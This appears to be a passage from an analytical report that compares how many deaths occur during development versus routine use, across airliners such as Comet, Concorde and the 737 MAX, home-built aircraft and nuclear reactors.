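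The airline stopped flying Comets after the Elba crash and resumed in March 1954, once engineers had made dozens of changes aimed at other possible causes. The second aircraft broke up about two weeks later, killing 21 people.

Flight testing could easily have revealed another of the Comet's faults. If a pilot raised the nose too far during take-off, the wing lost lift and the aircraft could not climb. In October 1952 a Comet ran off the end of a runway in Rome, without killing anyone. In March 1953 another crashed in Karachi on its delivery flight, killing 11. De Havilland then changed the shape of the wing's leading edge. The Karachi deaths count as routine use because the type was already certified and in service. If delivery counted as the last step of development, development's share of the deaths would rise from zero to 11 of 110 (10%).

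### Concorde and the Tu-144

Concorde and the Tupolev Tu-144 were the only supersonic airliners to carry passengers. They first flew within about two months of each other, around the start of 1969, and did much the same job. The development share is 0% for Concorde and 100% for the Tu-144.

All the deaths in Concorde accidents occurred on 25 July 2000. An Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner minutes earlier. A tyre burst and threw a heavy piece of rubber against the wing. The impact ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and two engines lost thrust. All 109 people aboard and four on the ground died.

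Concorde's fault was that a burst tyre could puncture a fuel tank. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres on Concordes in service. Six led to punctured tanks, but none of the 57 caused a disaster. Airlines and regulators made some changes but treated the remaining risk as tolerable, much as NASA did with foam striking the Shuttle.

Concorde's makers had flown it for more than 5,000 hours before certification, an unusually long test programme. The fleet made somewhat under 100,000 flights before the crash, so a tank was punctured about once every 15,000 flights. If test flights lasted two hours on average, there was only about a 15% chance of a puncture during the programme, and a smaller chance of a fire. A deliberate test of tyre debris against a full tank would have been far more informative.

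The Soviet Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. French and Soviet investigators never established the cause, so it is impossible to know whether more testing would have exposed a fault. In May 1978, a test flight of a new version, the Tu-144D, did expose a fault when leaking fuel caught fire. The pilots made a forced landing in a field, and two of the crew died.

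Both accidents are somewhat hard to classify. The Paris display was publicity, like the XB-70's last formation flight, but the aircraft had not yet entered service. The 1978 flight took place while an older version of the Tu-144 was carrying passengers. Counting the two deaths in 1978 as routine use, because the type was already in service, would lower the development share to 14 of 16 (88%).

The Tu-144 had no fatal crashes on passenger flights, but this is very weak evidence that it was safe. It made only 55 such flights before the Soviet airline Aeroflot withdrew it in June 1978. An airliner with 100 times Concorde's rate of fatal crashes per flight would have had about a 94% chance of completing 55 flights without one.

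Single accidents also dominate the combined share:

| Supersonic airliners | Development share |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft, all accidents | 16 of 129 deaths (12%) |
| Without the Concorde crash | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Without the Tu-144 crash in Paris | 2 of 115 (2%) |

Before its only fatal crash, Concorde had flown for 31 years without a death, so there were no deaths to divide between development and routine use. If the metal strip on the runway had landed a few metres to one side, Concorde might have retired without a death.

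### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and it kept activating after the pilots had counteracted its nose-down commands.

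Flight testing helped create the fault. Boeing originally intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016, after test flights showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, the company extended MCAS to those conditions and let it move the tail much further. MCAS then performed as designed in tests where the sensors were working.

Finding the fault required giving MCAS a false sensor reading and watching how a crew coped. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS command but not the sensor failure that would cause one. Boeing's pilots therefore never faced the several misleading alarms that accompanied the real failures. A simulator could have reproduced both the sensor failure and the alarms without risking anyone's life.

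Boeing had received at least one warning. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

Within weeks of the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

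### The 787

The Boeing 787 entered service in October 2011 and had no fatal accident until 12 June 2025, when an Air India flight crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported a month later that both engines had lost power after their fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other denies doing so.

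That preliminary report did not establish why the switches moved or what fault, if any, the 787 had. Flight testing could not have prevented the crash if a pilot moved the switches deliberately. It might have revealed an electrical or mechanical fault, but the chance would have been very small, because the fleet had flown for over 13 years without a similar accident.

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries overheated on two Boeing 787s within ten days. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the fleet for about three months. Before certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in service, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing's certification tests had not covered the most severe effects of a short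 circuit inside a battery cell.

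## Home-built aircraft: a large sample with a fixed test period

The Osprey and each of the airliners had one test programme and a handful of fatal accidents, so a single crash could decide the development share. Home-built aircraft offer a much larger sample. By 2012 the US fleet had nearly 33,000 of them, usually built from kits. Each new one must complete a test phase, usually of 25 or 40 flight hours, before it may carry passengers, so the division between testing and use is much the same across the fleet.

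The test phase has a narrower purpose than the Osprey's did. Most builders assemble a kit whose design others have already flown, so they are mainly looking for mistakes in how they built their own aircraft.

### How testing ends

The main source is *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. An inspector examines the finished aircraft once and issues a certificate that at first allows only test flights, away from populated areas and normally with only the pilot aboard. FAA guidance recommends 25 hours of testing if the aircraft has a certified combination of engine and propeller, and 40 hours otherwise.

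The builder then signs a logbook entry stating that the aircraft has flown the required hours and is safe. That signature is the closest equivalent to acceptance, so development ends there. The FAA did not have to check the test results, whereas British rules at the time required a test pilot from the regulator to accept them.

### Accidents by hours flown

The NTSB knew the flight hours of 1,622 home-built aircraft that had accidents between 2001 and 2010, and of 6,450 comparable factory-built aircraft. The table gives running totals. Its last two columns show the accidents in each band divided by the number of hours the band covers.

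| Hours the aircraft had flown | Home-built, running total | Factory-built, running total | Home-built accidents per hour of the band | Factory-built accidents per hour of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 102 | 12 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 to 10 | 152 | 18 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 40 | 288 | 64 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 to 100 | 551 | 184 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 to 500 | 1,265 | 622 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All | 1,622 | 6,450 | | |

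Aircraft with under 40 flight hours account for 288 of the 1,622 home-built accidents (18%) and 64 of the 6,450 factory-built ones (1%). These figures cover all accidents, most of which killed nobody.

The gap between 18% and 1% is partly due to age. About 85% of the factory-built aircraft had flown at least 1,000 hours, compared with 6% of the home-builts, which means far fewer factory-built aircraft were new enough to crash in their first 40 hours. Comparing early and later hours within each fleet is fairer. The home-built fleet averaged about 15 accidents for each of the first ten flight hours and 4.5 for each of the next thirty. The factory-built figure barely changed, from 1.8 to 1.5.

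Most of the excess is therefore in the first ten hours. If those hours had been only as dangerous as the next thirty, home-builts would have had about 45 accidents during them instead of 152. The rest of the test phase looks no more dangerous than the 60 hours after it. Ending the test phase at ten hours would cut development's share of accidents from 18% to 9%, even if exactly the same accidents happened.

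Ron Wanttaja, a retired engineer who keeps a database of home-built accidents, found a second peak in accidents between 40 and 70 hours. He suggests two reasons in Kitplanes' *Homebuilt Aircraft Safety 1998-2008*. Once testing is over, owners start using the aircraft for real journeys, on which they run out of fuel or meet bad weather. The aircraft also has its first annual inspection around then, and amateur mechanics miss parts that are wearing out.

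### What the hour counts leave out

A home-built flies 50 or 60 hours a year on average, so it needs eight to ten years to reach 500 hours, and some owners stop flying long before then. The figure for 100 to 500 hours is therefore low partly because fewer aircraft fly that many hours. This affects the figure for the first ten hours much less, because most new aircraft complete them within months.

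Forty hours also only approximates the test phase. In a 2011 survey by the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), which represents amateur builders, 22% of respondents who gave their test requirement had to complete only 25 hours. If the same proportion applied to the accident aircraft, about 15 of the 288 accidents would count as routine use, and development's share would fall from 18% to 17%. Hour meters can also run during ground tests, and Wanttaja found one aircraft that crashed on its first flight with 13 hours already recorded.

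A rough hazard ratio needs an estimate of the hours flown. Wanttaja puts the number of new home-builts at about 1,300 a year. Over ten years, 13,000 aircraft flying 40 hours each would make 520,000 hours. The whole home-built fleet flew roughly 8.5 million hours in that time, based on the FAA activity figures in the NTSB study. The study counts 2,134 home-builts in accidents, including those with unknown hours. Assuming that 18% of them also crashed in their first 40 hours gives these rates:

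| Hours the aircraft had flown | Estimated accidents | Estimated hours flown | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 200 | 130,000 | 154 |
| First 40, including the first 10 | 379 | 520,000 | 73 |
| After 40 | 1,755 | 7,980,000 | 22 |

A home-built aircraft was about 3.3 times as likely to have an accident in an hour of its first 40 as in a later hour, and about seven times as likely in an hour of its first ten. If only 1,000 new aircraft were completed each year, the ratios would be about 4.4 and 9. Even the higher 40-hour ratio is well below the Osprey's ratio of about 10, though the Osprey figure counts only destroyed aircraft and the home-built figure includes less serious accidents. Proven kit designs probably explain part of the difference. Ordinary flying in a home-built is also fairly dangerous, which lowers the ratio.

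Home-builts had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per flight hour as comparable factory-built aircraft. *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found a threefold difference in Australia between 1988 and 2010. Early accidents explain little of the gap, since leaving out the first 40 hours would lower the American home-built rate by only about an eighth.

### Accidents and deaths in 2011

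Records from the decade did not reliably show whether an aircraft was still in its test phase, so the NTSB investigated every 2011 accident involving a home-built aircraft in detail. Of the 224 accidents, 54 were fatal, and they killed 67 people.

| Accidents in 2011 | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test phase | 34 of 224 (15%) | 8 of 54 (15%) | 9 of 67 (13%) |
| First flights after a sale | 14 of 224 (6%) | 5 of 54 (9%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |

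Development accounts for 13% of deaths. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine development deaths, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 24%. Development's share of accidents is similar because nearly all home-builts are small. Pilots were alone in 32 of the 34 test-phase accidents, and even in routine use the aircraft carried only about 1.4 people on average.

Two more people crashed on the first flights of aircraft they had never registered, and one of these crashes was fatal. Neither aircraft had a certificate, so neither had formally begun its test phase. Counting both crashes under development would raise development's share to 36 of 224 accidents (16%) and at least 10 of 67 deaths (15%).

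These two are among ten accidents on an aircraft's first flight. Owners had built 102 of the 227 aircraft involved in accidents that year, so first flights account for about one in ten of the owner-built group. This share leaves out the first flights that went well, so it doesn't measure the risk of a first flight. Wanttaja estimates 90 to 110 first-flight accidents among 11,700 new aircraft from 1998 to 2006, or just under 1%. In a whole year, 0.87% of the home-built fleet had an accident, so one first flight carried about as much risk as a year of ordinary flying. New rockets also fail most often on their first flights, but at a much higher rate.

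Mistakes in construction caused almost a quarter of the first-flight accidents, compared with about 5% of all home-built accidents. More than a third of the construction mistakes involved the fuel system. In April 2011, a loose fuel-line fitting started a fire in an aircraft that had flown for about four hours. The pilot put out the fire and landed in a pasture. Ground tests can find many such faults without risking anyone, and in its *Safety Recommendation* (2012), the NTSB asked the FAA to require a fuel-system ground test before issuing a certificate.

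### When a proven aircraft meets a new pilot

In August 2011 a pilot took off from an airfield in Ohio in a Lancair 235 that he had bought from its builder eleven months earlier. The plane had flown 1,131 hours since 1990, but he had reportedly not flown it since buying it. The aircraft rolled from side to side just above the runway, climbed over a row of hangars and dived into trees, killing him.

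This accident was one of 14 in 2011 that happened on the first flight after a sale. The 14 accidents killed six people, two-thirds as many as died in the entire test phase. New owners were flying in nine of them, one without a pilot's licence. In two others, professional pilots were delivering the aircraft, so general flying experience did not always prevent an accident.

There were more accidents on first flights after a sale (14) than on first flights of new aircraft (10), but there were also more first flights after a sale. Wanttaja's *Secondhand Safety* estimates that about 1,500 home-builts changed hands in 2009 and that builders completed about 1,000. If the numbers were similar in 2011, about 0.9% of first flights after a sale ended in an accident, compared with 1% of first flights of new aircraft. The two risks therefore look similar, though the counts are small.

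A larger share of buyers' accidents than of builders' accidents happens in their first ten hours. Wanttaja concludes that buyers are more likely to crash in that period, but the share doesn't account for how many buyers there were. His later figures in Kitplanes' *Buying Trouble*, which cover 1998 to 2016, suggest the opposite. During those years, about 2,000 home-builts changed hands annually and about half as many new ones joined the fleet.

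| 1998 to 2016 | Buyers | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,619 | 1,577 |
| Share in the pilot's first five hours in that type of aircraft | 19.5% | 14% |
| Accidents in those five hours | About 316 | About 221 |
| Aircraft bought or completed | About 38,000 | About 19,000 |
| Accidents in those five hours per aircraft | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Per aircraft, a buyer's first five hours were about 70% as risky as a builder's. A builder faces both an untested aircraft and unfamiliar controls, while a buyer mostly faces just the unfamiliar controls. Since the buyer's risk was less than a third lower, much of the early danger must come from the pilot's unfamiliarity with the aircraft. The pilots in the 2011 test-phase accidents had a median of 1,000 total flight hours, but a median of only four hours in the type they were flying.

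Differences in preparation and aircraft complicate the comparison between builders and buyers. Builders spend years preparing and often know other owners of the same design. Buyers more often fly older aircraft with a tailwheel, which makes an aircraft harder to control on the ground. A used aircraft can also have hidden faults. One buyer lost engine power on the way home because debris had blocked a fuel filter, and the previous owner had forged the mechanic's signature on the last inspection. The NTSB did not have the data to determine whether buyers or builders ran the greater risk.

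Still, the hours an airframe has flown are a poor guide to the safety of its next flight if the pilot is new to the aircraft. Mel Apt's death on his first flight in the X-2 was a similar case within a test programme. With home-builts, this danger can return at every sale, long after the first owner has signed off the tests. The resulting deaths count as routine use unless the aircraft is still under test. Counting all 14 first flights after a sale as development would raise development's share of deaths from 13% to as much as 22% (15 of 67).

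In 2010 an FAA safety board on which Wanttaja served considered putting every newly sold home-built back under test restrictions, including a ban on passengers, for the first 10 to 20 flight hours after the sale. It dropped the idea because Wanttaja's data showed only four cases in ten years in which a passenger had died. The restrictions might have made new owners prepare more carefully, but banning passengers would not have taught them to fly an unfamiliar aircraft.

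### Later figures and a change in the rules

Fatal accidents in home-builts have become less common since the study. AviationPros' *EAA Reports Major Improvement For Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety in 2013* gives 50 for the 2012 fiscal year and 35 for 2013. According to the EAA, there were 39 in 2022, 28 in 2023 and 29 in 2024. There were 29 again in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September (EAA, 2026). None of these totals separates testing from routine use, so they cannot show whether the 13% share of deaths has changed.

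FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023) introduced another way to move from the test phase to routine use. Instead of flying a fixed number of hours, builders can complete 17 test tasks, and the test phase ends when they finish them, as General Aviation News (2023) explains. EAA's *FAA Releases Policy Memo on Task-Based Phase I* reports that the FAA has since opened this option to all owners of home-builts.

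Tasks are a more sensible standard than hours, because a pilot can fly for 40 hours and learn little about the aircraft. But an aircraft with 30 hours may now be in either testing or routine use, so a future study would need each aircraft's logbook to repeat the NTSB's comparison.

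## Nuclear reactors: experiments, prototypes and power stations

Development's share of deaths from nuclear reactors depends mostly on a single accident, unlike its share for home-built aircraft, which have had hundreds of crashes. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about four times as many people within months as accidental chain reactions have killed in all civil reactor experiments and prototypes. Development's share is therefore small, even though close to half of the accidents that damaged a reactor core happened in experimental reactors and prototypes.

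Both counts leave out weapons and naval reactors. They therefore exclude the 1957 fire at Windscale, England, in a reactor that made plutonium for bombs, and eight deaths aboard a Soviet nuclear submarine in 1961, which Atomic Archive's *Major Nuclear Reactor Incidents* lists.

### Damaged cores

The fuel in a reactor's core keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. It can melt if the coolant fails, or if the chain reaction speeds up and produces heat faster than the coolant can carry it away.

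*How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque) lists core melts by plant and year. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) gives a shorter list that also covers experimental reactors. The table combines the two lists and adds two early reactors in Idaho, EBR-I and SL-1.

| Reactor | Year | Type | What happened | Phase |
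|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-I, Idaho | 1955 | Experimental | The core melted during a test | Development |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, California | 1959 | Experimental | Part of the core melted | Development |
| SL-1, Idaho | 1961 | Prototype | A power surge destroyed the reactor | Development |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | 1966 | Prototype | Loose metal blocked the coolant | Development |
| Chapelcross 2, Scotland | 1967 | Commercial | Some fuel melted | Routine use |
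| Lucens, Switzerland | 1969 | Experimental | The coolant system failed | Development |
| Saint-Laurent A1, France | 1969 | Commercial | Some fuel melted | Routine use |
| Three Mile Island 2, Pennsylvania | 1979 | Commercial | About half the core melted | Routine use |
| Saint-Laurent A2, France | 1980 | Commercial | Part of the core overheated | Routine use |
| Chernobyl 4, Ukraine | 1986 | Commercial | The reactor exploded and burned | Routine use |
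| Greifswald 5, East Germany | 1989 | Commercial | Faulty valves led to a partial melt | Routine use |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1 to 3, Japan | 2011 | Commercial | A tsunami cut off cooling and three cores melted | Routine use |

Five of the 12 accidents (42%) happened during development, or 5 of 14 cores (36%) if Fukushima's three reactors are counted separately. All five happened before 1970, when they made up 71% of the seven accidents to date. Every accident since then has been at a commercial power station.

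Some of the labels are debatable. Fermi 1 was a breeder reactor, designed to make more fuel than it used, and its owners wanted both to sell electricity and to show that the design worked. Atomic Archive calls it experimental, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of Nuclear Accidents Worldwide* calls it the only American breeder to operate commercially. Counting it as commercial would lower development's share to 4 of 12 (33%). Chapelcross 2 supplied electricity but also made plutonium for weapons, and leaving it out would raise the share to 5 of 11 (45%).

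The accidents also differ greatly in severity. The one at Fermi 1 damaged only a few bundles of fuel. According to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*, engineers did not find the cause, a loose piece of zirconium beneath the core, until the following August. Rose and Sweeting list Lucens as a core melt but later write that its core probably did not melt, although the accident wrecked the reactor. If we count only accidents that ruined a reactor or much of its core, three happened during development (EBR-I, SL-1 and Lucens) and three during routine use (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), so development's share is 50%.

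Other lists are longer. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites a count of about 20 core melts in military and commercial reactors since the early 1950s. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the industry's own World Nuclear Association, counts about ten besides Three Mile Island, Greifswald, Chernobyl and Fukushima, most of them in military or experimental reactors. It also notes that engineers in Idaho deliberately tested some experimental reactors to destruction, to check that a surge of power would shut down the chain reaction by itself. Counting those tests as losses would raise development's share, but they were planned.

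A hazard ratio is harder to estimate than a share, because it depends on which reactors count as development reactors. The seven commercial accidents occurred in roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one every 2,100 reactor-years. If experimental and prototype power reactors had run for 500 reactor-years, a purely illustrative figure, their five accidents would give them an accident rate about 21 times as high. Including the many small research reactors at universities would lower the ratio considerably.

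### SL-1 and the critical experiments

SL-1 was the US Army's prototype of a small reactor to power remote bases. It started up in August 1958, according to Idaho National Laboratory. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting its control rods, which absorb neutrons and hold back the chain reaction. One of them lifted the central rod much too far by hand. The power surged, water flashed into steam, and the blast killed all three.

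The SL-1 accident happened during maintenance, but it counts as development because the Army was still using the reactor to find out how such a reactor would perform. Maintenance on a reactor in service would count as routine use. The accident also exposed a weakness in the design, since moving one rod was enough to start a runaway chain reaction.

A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can happen wherever enough uranium or plutonium comes together, including in a tank at a fuel factory. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) describes 22 such accidents in processing plants and 38 with reactors or critical experiments, in which physicists bring nuclear material close to a chain reaction to measure how it behaves. The 38 accidents killed 12 people. Three died at SL-1 and five at weapons laboratories in the United States, the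 Soviet Union and, in 1997, Russia. Another died at a research reactor in Yugoslavia in 1958, two at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute in 1971 and one at a research reactor in Argentina in 1983.

Together with the three at SL-1, that makes seven deaths in civil development. As with the X-15, research was arguably the intended use of the Yugoslav and Argentine reactors. Their two deaths would then count as routine use, leaving five in development.

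Few people died in these accidents because the operators were usually far away. In a foreword to the Los Alamos review, Hugh Paxton, who worked there in the early decades, recalls that the operator in the first accidental burst he was near exclaimed "a disaster!" Everyone was a quarter of a mile away, and neither that burst nor the later ones hurt anybody. *Criticality Accidents*, a summary of accidents at US Atomic Energy Commission sites, records 14 during experiments, with two deaths. Both victims, at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, had been assembling the material by hand. Experiments run by remote control still went wrong, but usually with nobody close enough to die, much as clearing the launch pad protects people when a rocket fails.

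The last reported criticality accident anywhere was in 1999, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020). It killed two workers at a Japanese plant that was preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. They are not in the main count, which covers reactors and experiments. They would also be hard to classify as development or routine use, because the plant was doing its ordinary work but the fuel was for research.

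### Deaths from Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl killed two workers. Another 134 people developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very large dose of radiation, and 28 of them died, according to Little's fortieth-anniversary review, *Health effects on humans* (2026). The World Nuclear Association says those 28 died within three months of the accident.

Including these 30 early deaths, development accounts for 7 of 37 deaths (19%). Before the explosion, it accounted for all 7, because no accident at a civil power reactor had yet killed anyone with radiation. These figures exclude falls, burns from steam pipes and other industrial accidents at reactor sites.

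The number of later deaths is much less certain. By mid-2005, experts had attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to the radiation, according to a United Nations press release in Scoop's *Chernobyl* (2005). The release also includes a projection from the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005) that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from it. Eight UN organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, agreed on the Forum's report with Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

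The 4,000 deaths are a projection for about 600,000 of the most exposed people, mainly clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the worst-contaminated areas. Roughly a quarter of them, or 150,000 people, would die of cancer anyway, so the accident would raise the number of cancer deaths by less than 3%. In 2006 the WHO added people in less contaminated parts of the three countries, which brought its projection to about 9,000.

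A much higher figure comes from TORCH-2016, a report that Friends of the Earth Austria commissioned and the city government of Vienna funded. As The News International's *Chernobyl's ongoing toll* (2016) explains, it starts with UNSCEAR's estimate of the collective dose, which is the sum of the doses that everyone received. It then multiplies that dose by the risk of a fatal cancer per unit:

400,000 person-sieverts × 0.10 deaths per person-sievert = 40,000 deaths

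The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. On that assumption, a tiny dose to each of millions of people causes as many deaths as the same total dose shared among a few thousand. Studies cannot confirm this directly at very low doses, because the extra cancers would be too few to detect among those that occur anyway. UNSCEAR itself has declined to project deaths from such doses.

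The 10% risk is also disputed. Radiation-protection bodies have traditionally halved the risk for doses received slowly, which would reduce the projection to 20,000. Little's review gives some support to the higher figure, because it finds little evidence that spreading a dose over time made it less harmful to the people exposed after Chernobyl. But some of the underlying estimates are extremely imprecise. In a study of breast cancer in Russia's Bryansk region, the confidence interval for the excess risk per unit of dose runs from about zero to 1,550 times the normal risk.

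Thyroid cancer is the clearest effect of Chernobyl's radiation so far. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors* reports UNSCEAR's finding that the radiation caused about 5,000 of the 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. These are cases, not deaths, and doctors can usually treat the disease successfully.

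### Deaths from Fukushima

Nobody at Fukushima developed acute radiation syndrome. In 2018 the Japanese government acknowledged that one worker had died of cancer after exposure at the site.

The evacuation was far deadlier. Visualizing Energy reports that more than 2,200 evacuees died from the stress and exhaustion of moving, from illness after hospitals closed, and by suicide. According to Little, deaths among elderly people evacuated from nursing care rose by 50% to 200%, probably because the move disrupted their care. The earthquake and tsunami, which killed about 18,500 people directly, would have forced some of the evacuees out of their homes anyway, so 2,200 is probably too high a toll to attribute to the reactors alone.

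But the evacuation also prevented some radiation exposure, and nobody knows exactly how many lives that saved. According to Little, the collective dose to Japan's population over ten years is 32,000 person-sieverts. Applying the TORCH method to that dose would give 3,200 cancer deaths, or 1,600 if the risk per sievert is half as large. UNSCEAR and the WHO expect any effect to be too small to detect.

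| Deaths included | Development | Routine use | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths only | 7 | 30 | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Early deaths and the Fukushima evacuation | 7 | 2,230 | 7 of 2,237 (0.3%) |
| Early deaths and 4,000 projected for Chernobyl | 7 | 4,002 | 7 of 4,009 (0.2%) |
| Early deaths and 40,000 projected for Chernobyl | 7 | 40,030 | 7 of 40,037 (0.02%) |

The 4,000 includes the 28 people who died of radiation syndrome, so the third row adds only the two workers whom the explosion killed.

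Some of the experimental reactors also released radioactive material, but including projected cancer deaths would not change the result much. Even 100 such deaths would raise development's share to only 107 of 4,109 deaths (2.6%). A complete count of evacuation deaths would also need to cover the roughly 340,000 people whom the Soviet authorities and their successors relocated after Chernobyl, which would lower development's share.

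### Whether Chernobyl was a test accident

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded during a safety test, in its third year of commercial operation. The pumps that cool the core need power even after the reactor shuts down, and if the station lost its outside electricity supply, its diesel generators took about a minute to provide that power. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops and can still generate some electricity. The engineers planned to cut off the steam and see whether the turbine could keep the pumps running until the generators took over.

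The crew began reducing power on 25 April, but grid controllers asked them to wait, so the night shift ran the test. The power then fell far below the planned level. To raise it, the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which left the reactor unstable. They had also disabled some of the automatic shutdown signals.

The test began at 1.23 a.m. About half a minute later someone pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the control rods entered the core, the graphite sections at their lower ends pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, and for a few seconds this sped up the chain reaction instead of stopping it.

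The obvious argument for counting Chernobyl as a development accident is that it happened during a test. Three attempts since 1982 to show that the turbine could power the pumps had failed, and it is reasonable to think that the matter should have been settled before the reactor entered service. The strange behaviour of the control rods also suggests an immature design. Physicists had noticed the effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, but the designers did not correct it in the reactors already running. The risk was underappreciated, much like that of the Shuttle's booster seals.

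Most compilers of accident data file Chernobyl under commercial power, although the accident happened during a test. The reactor had been supplying electricity since December 1983, and other reactors of the same type had done so for more than a decade. The crew was testing a back-up system at a working power station, just before a planned maintenance shutdown. Airlines and power companies test equipment throughout its life, so a technology would never leave development if every such test counted as part of it. Under the definition used for the other technologies, the Chernobyl deaths belong to routine use.

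Moving them would raise development's share of early deaths from 19% to 100% (37 of 37), a larger change than reclassifying both Shuttle accidents would make. Its share of damaged cores would rise only from 5 of 12 to 6 of 12. If the count also included the 4,000 projected deaths and those from the Fukushima evacuation, development's share of deaths would be 4,009 of 6,209 (65%).

The 1955 accident at EBR-I shows how much the setting mattered. Touran (2022) compares it with Chernobyl because it also happened during a test in which the crew had disabled an automatic shutdown signal. According to *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, an operator used the wrong shutdown method when the power rose too fast, and the core melted. Nobody was hurt at EBR-I, a tiny reactor in the Idaho desert, and the accident led designers to change how they hold the fuel in place. Chernobyl's reactor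 was thousands of times as powerful, had built up more than two years' worth of radioactive waste in its fuel, and stood a few kilometres from a town of nearly 50,000 people.

### Core melts as experience grew

In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 American reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. The core at Three Mile Island melted less than four years later. By the study's estimate, the probability of a core melt in the US within that time was under 2%.

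Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts at commercial reactors (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. Two of them happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000. The actual risk when the study appeared was therefore probably 4 to 10 times the prediction.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to risks that the study missed. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, a possibility left out of the study's estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the crew took harmful actions of a kind that analysts did not yet model. Benjamin and colleagues regard only Fukushima as the result of a known danger, and counting it alone gives one melt in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. They concede that others would call the tsunami an underappreciated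 risk too.

The comparison is a little unfair because the study assessed American reactors. Applied worldwide, its figure implies only about a 4% chance of three or more core melts in 15,000 reactor-years. But American power reactors had run for about 3,700 reactor-years by the end of 2011, with one melt on this count. The study's figure implies a 17% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record alone does not refute the prediction.

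Three accidents are too few to prove that reactors became safer. Even if the risk had stayed constant, there would have been an 18% chance that at least two of the three would happen in the first 4,000 reactor-years.

The longer list of seven commercial accidents gives stronger evidence. Six had happened by the end of 1989, after roughly 5,300 reactor-years, and only one happened in the roughly 9,500 reactor-years that followed. If the risk had been constant, the chance of at least six happening that early would be about 1%. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because a cut-off just after an accident makes the earlier period look worse, and several of the six did only limited damage.

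Rose and Sweeting used smaller accidents to test whether safety improved with experience, since there were too few core melts to analyse. A list of 16 relevant accidents and incidents from the Guardian newspaper showed no clear improvement. On a list of nearly 100 compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. This 2.5-fold improvement is modest, given that experience had grown about 150-fold by then.

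Their fitted curve for the later decades implies that the accident rate halves about every 13,000 reactor-years, with a plausible range from about 6,600 to 70,000. For the rockets and the Shuttle, the risk of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights. Reactor-years and flights are not comparable units, but 440 reactors take about 30 years to accumulate 13,000 reactor-years, while a busy launcher can make 40 flights in a few years. Rockets also began with far more faults to find.

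The data behind these results are poor. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps reports of nuclear incidents public for only 12 months, so researchers rely on lists compiled by journalists and academics. On Sovacool's list, American reactors have more than three times the accident rate of reactors elsewhere, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors were more dangerous or their accidents were better documented. If reporting improved over the decades, the lists would understate how much the industry learned to prevent accidents.

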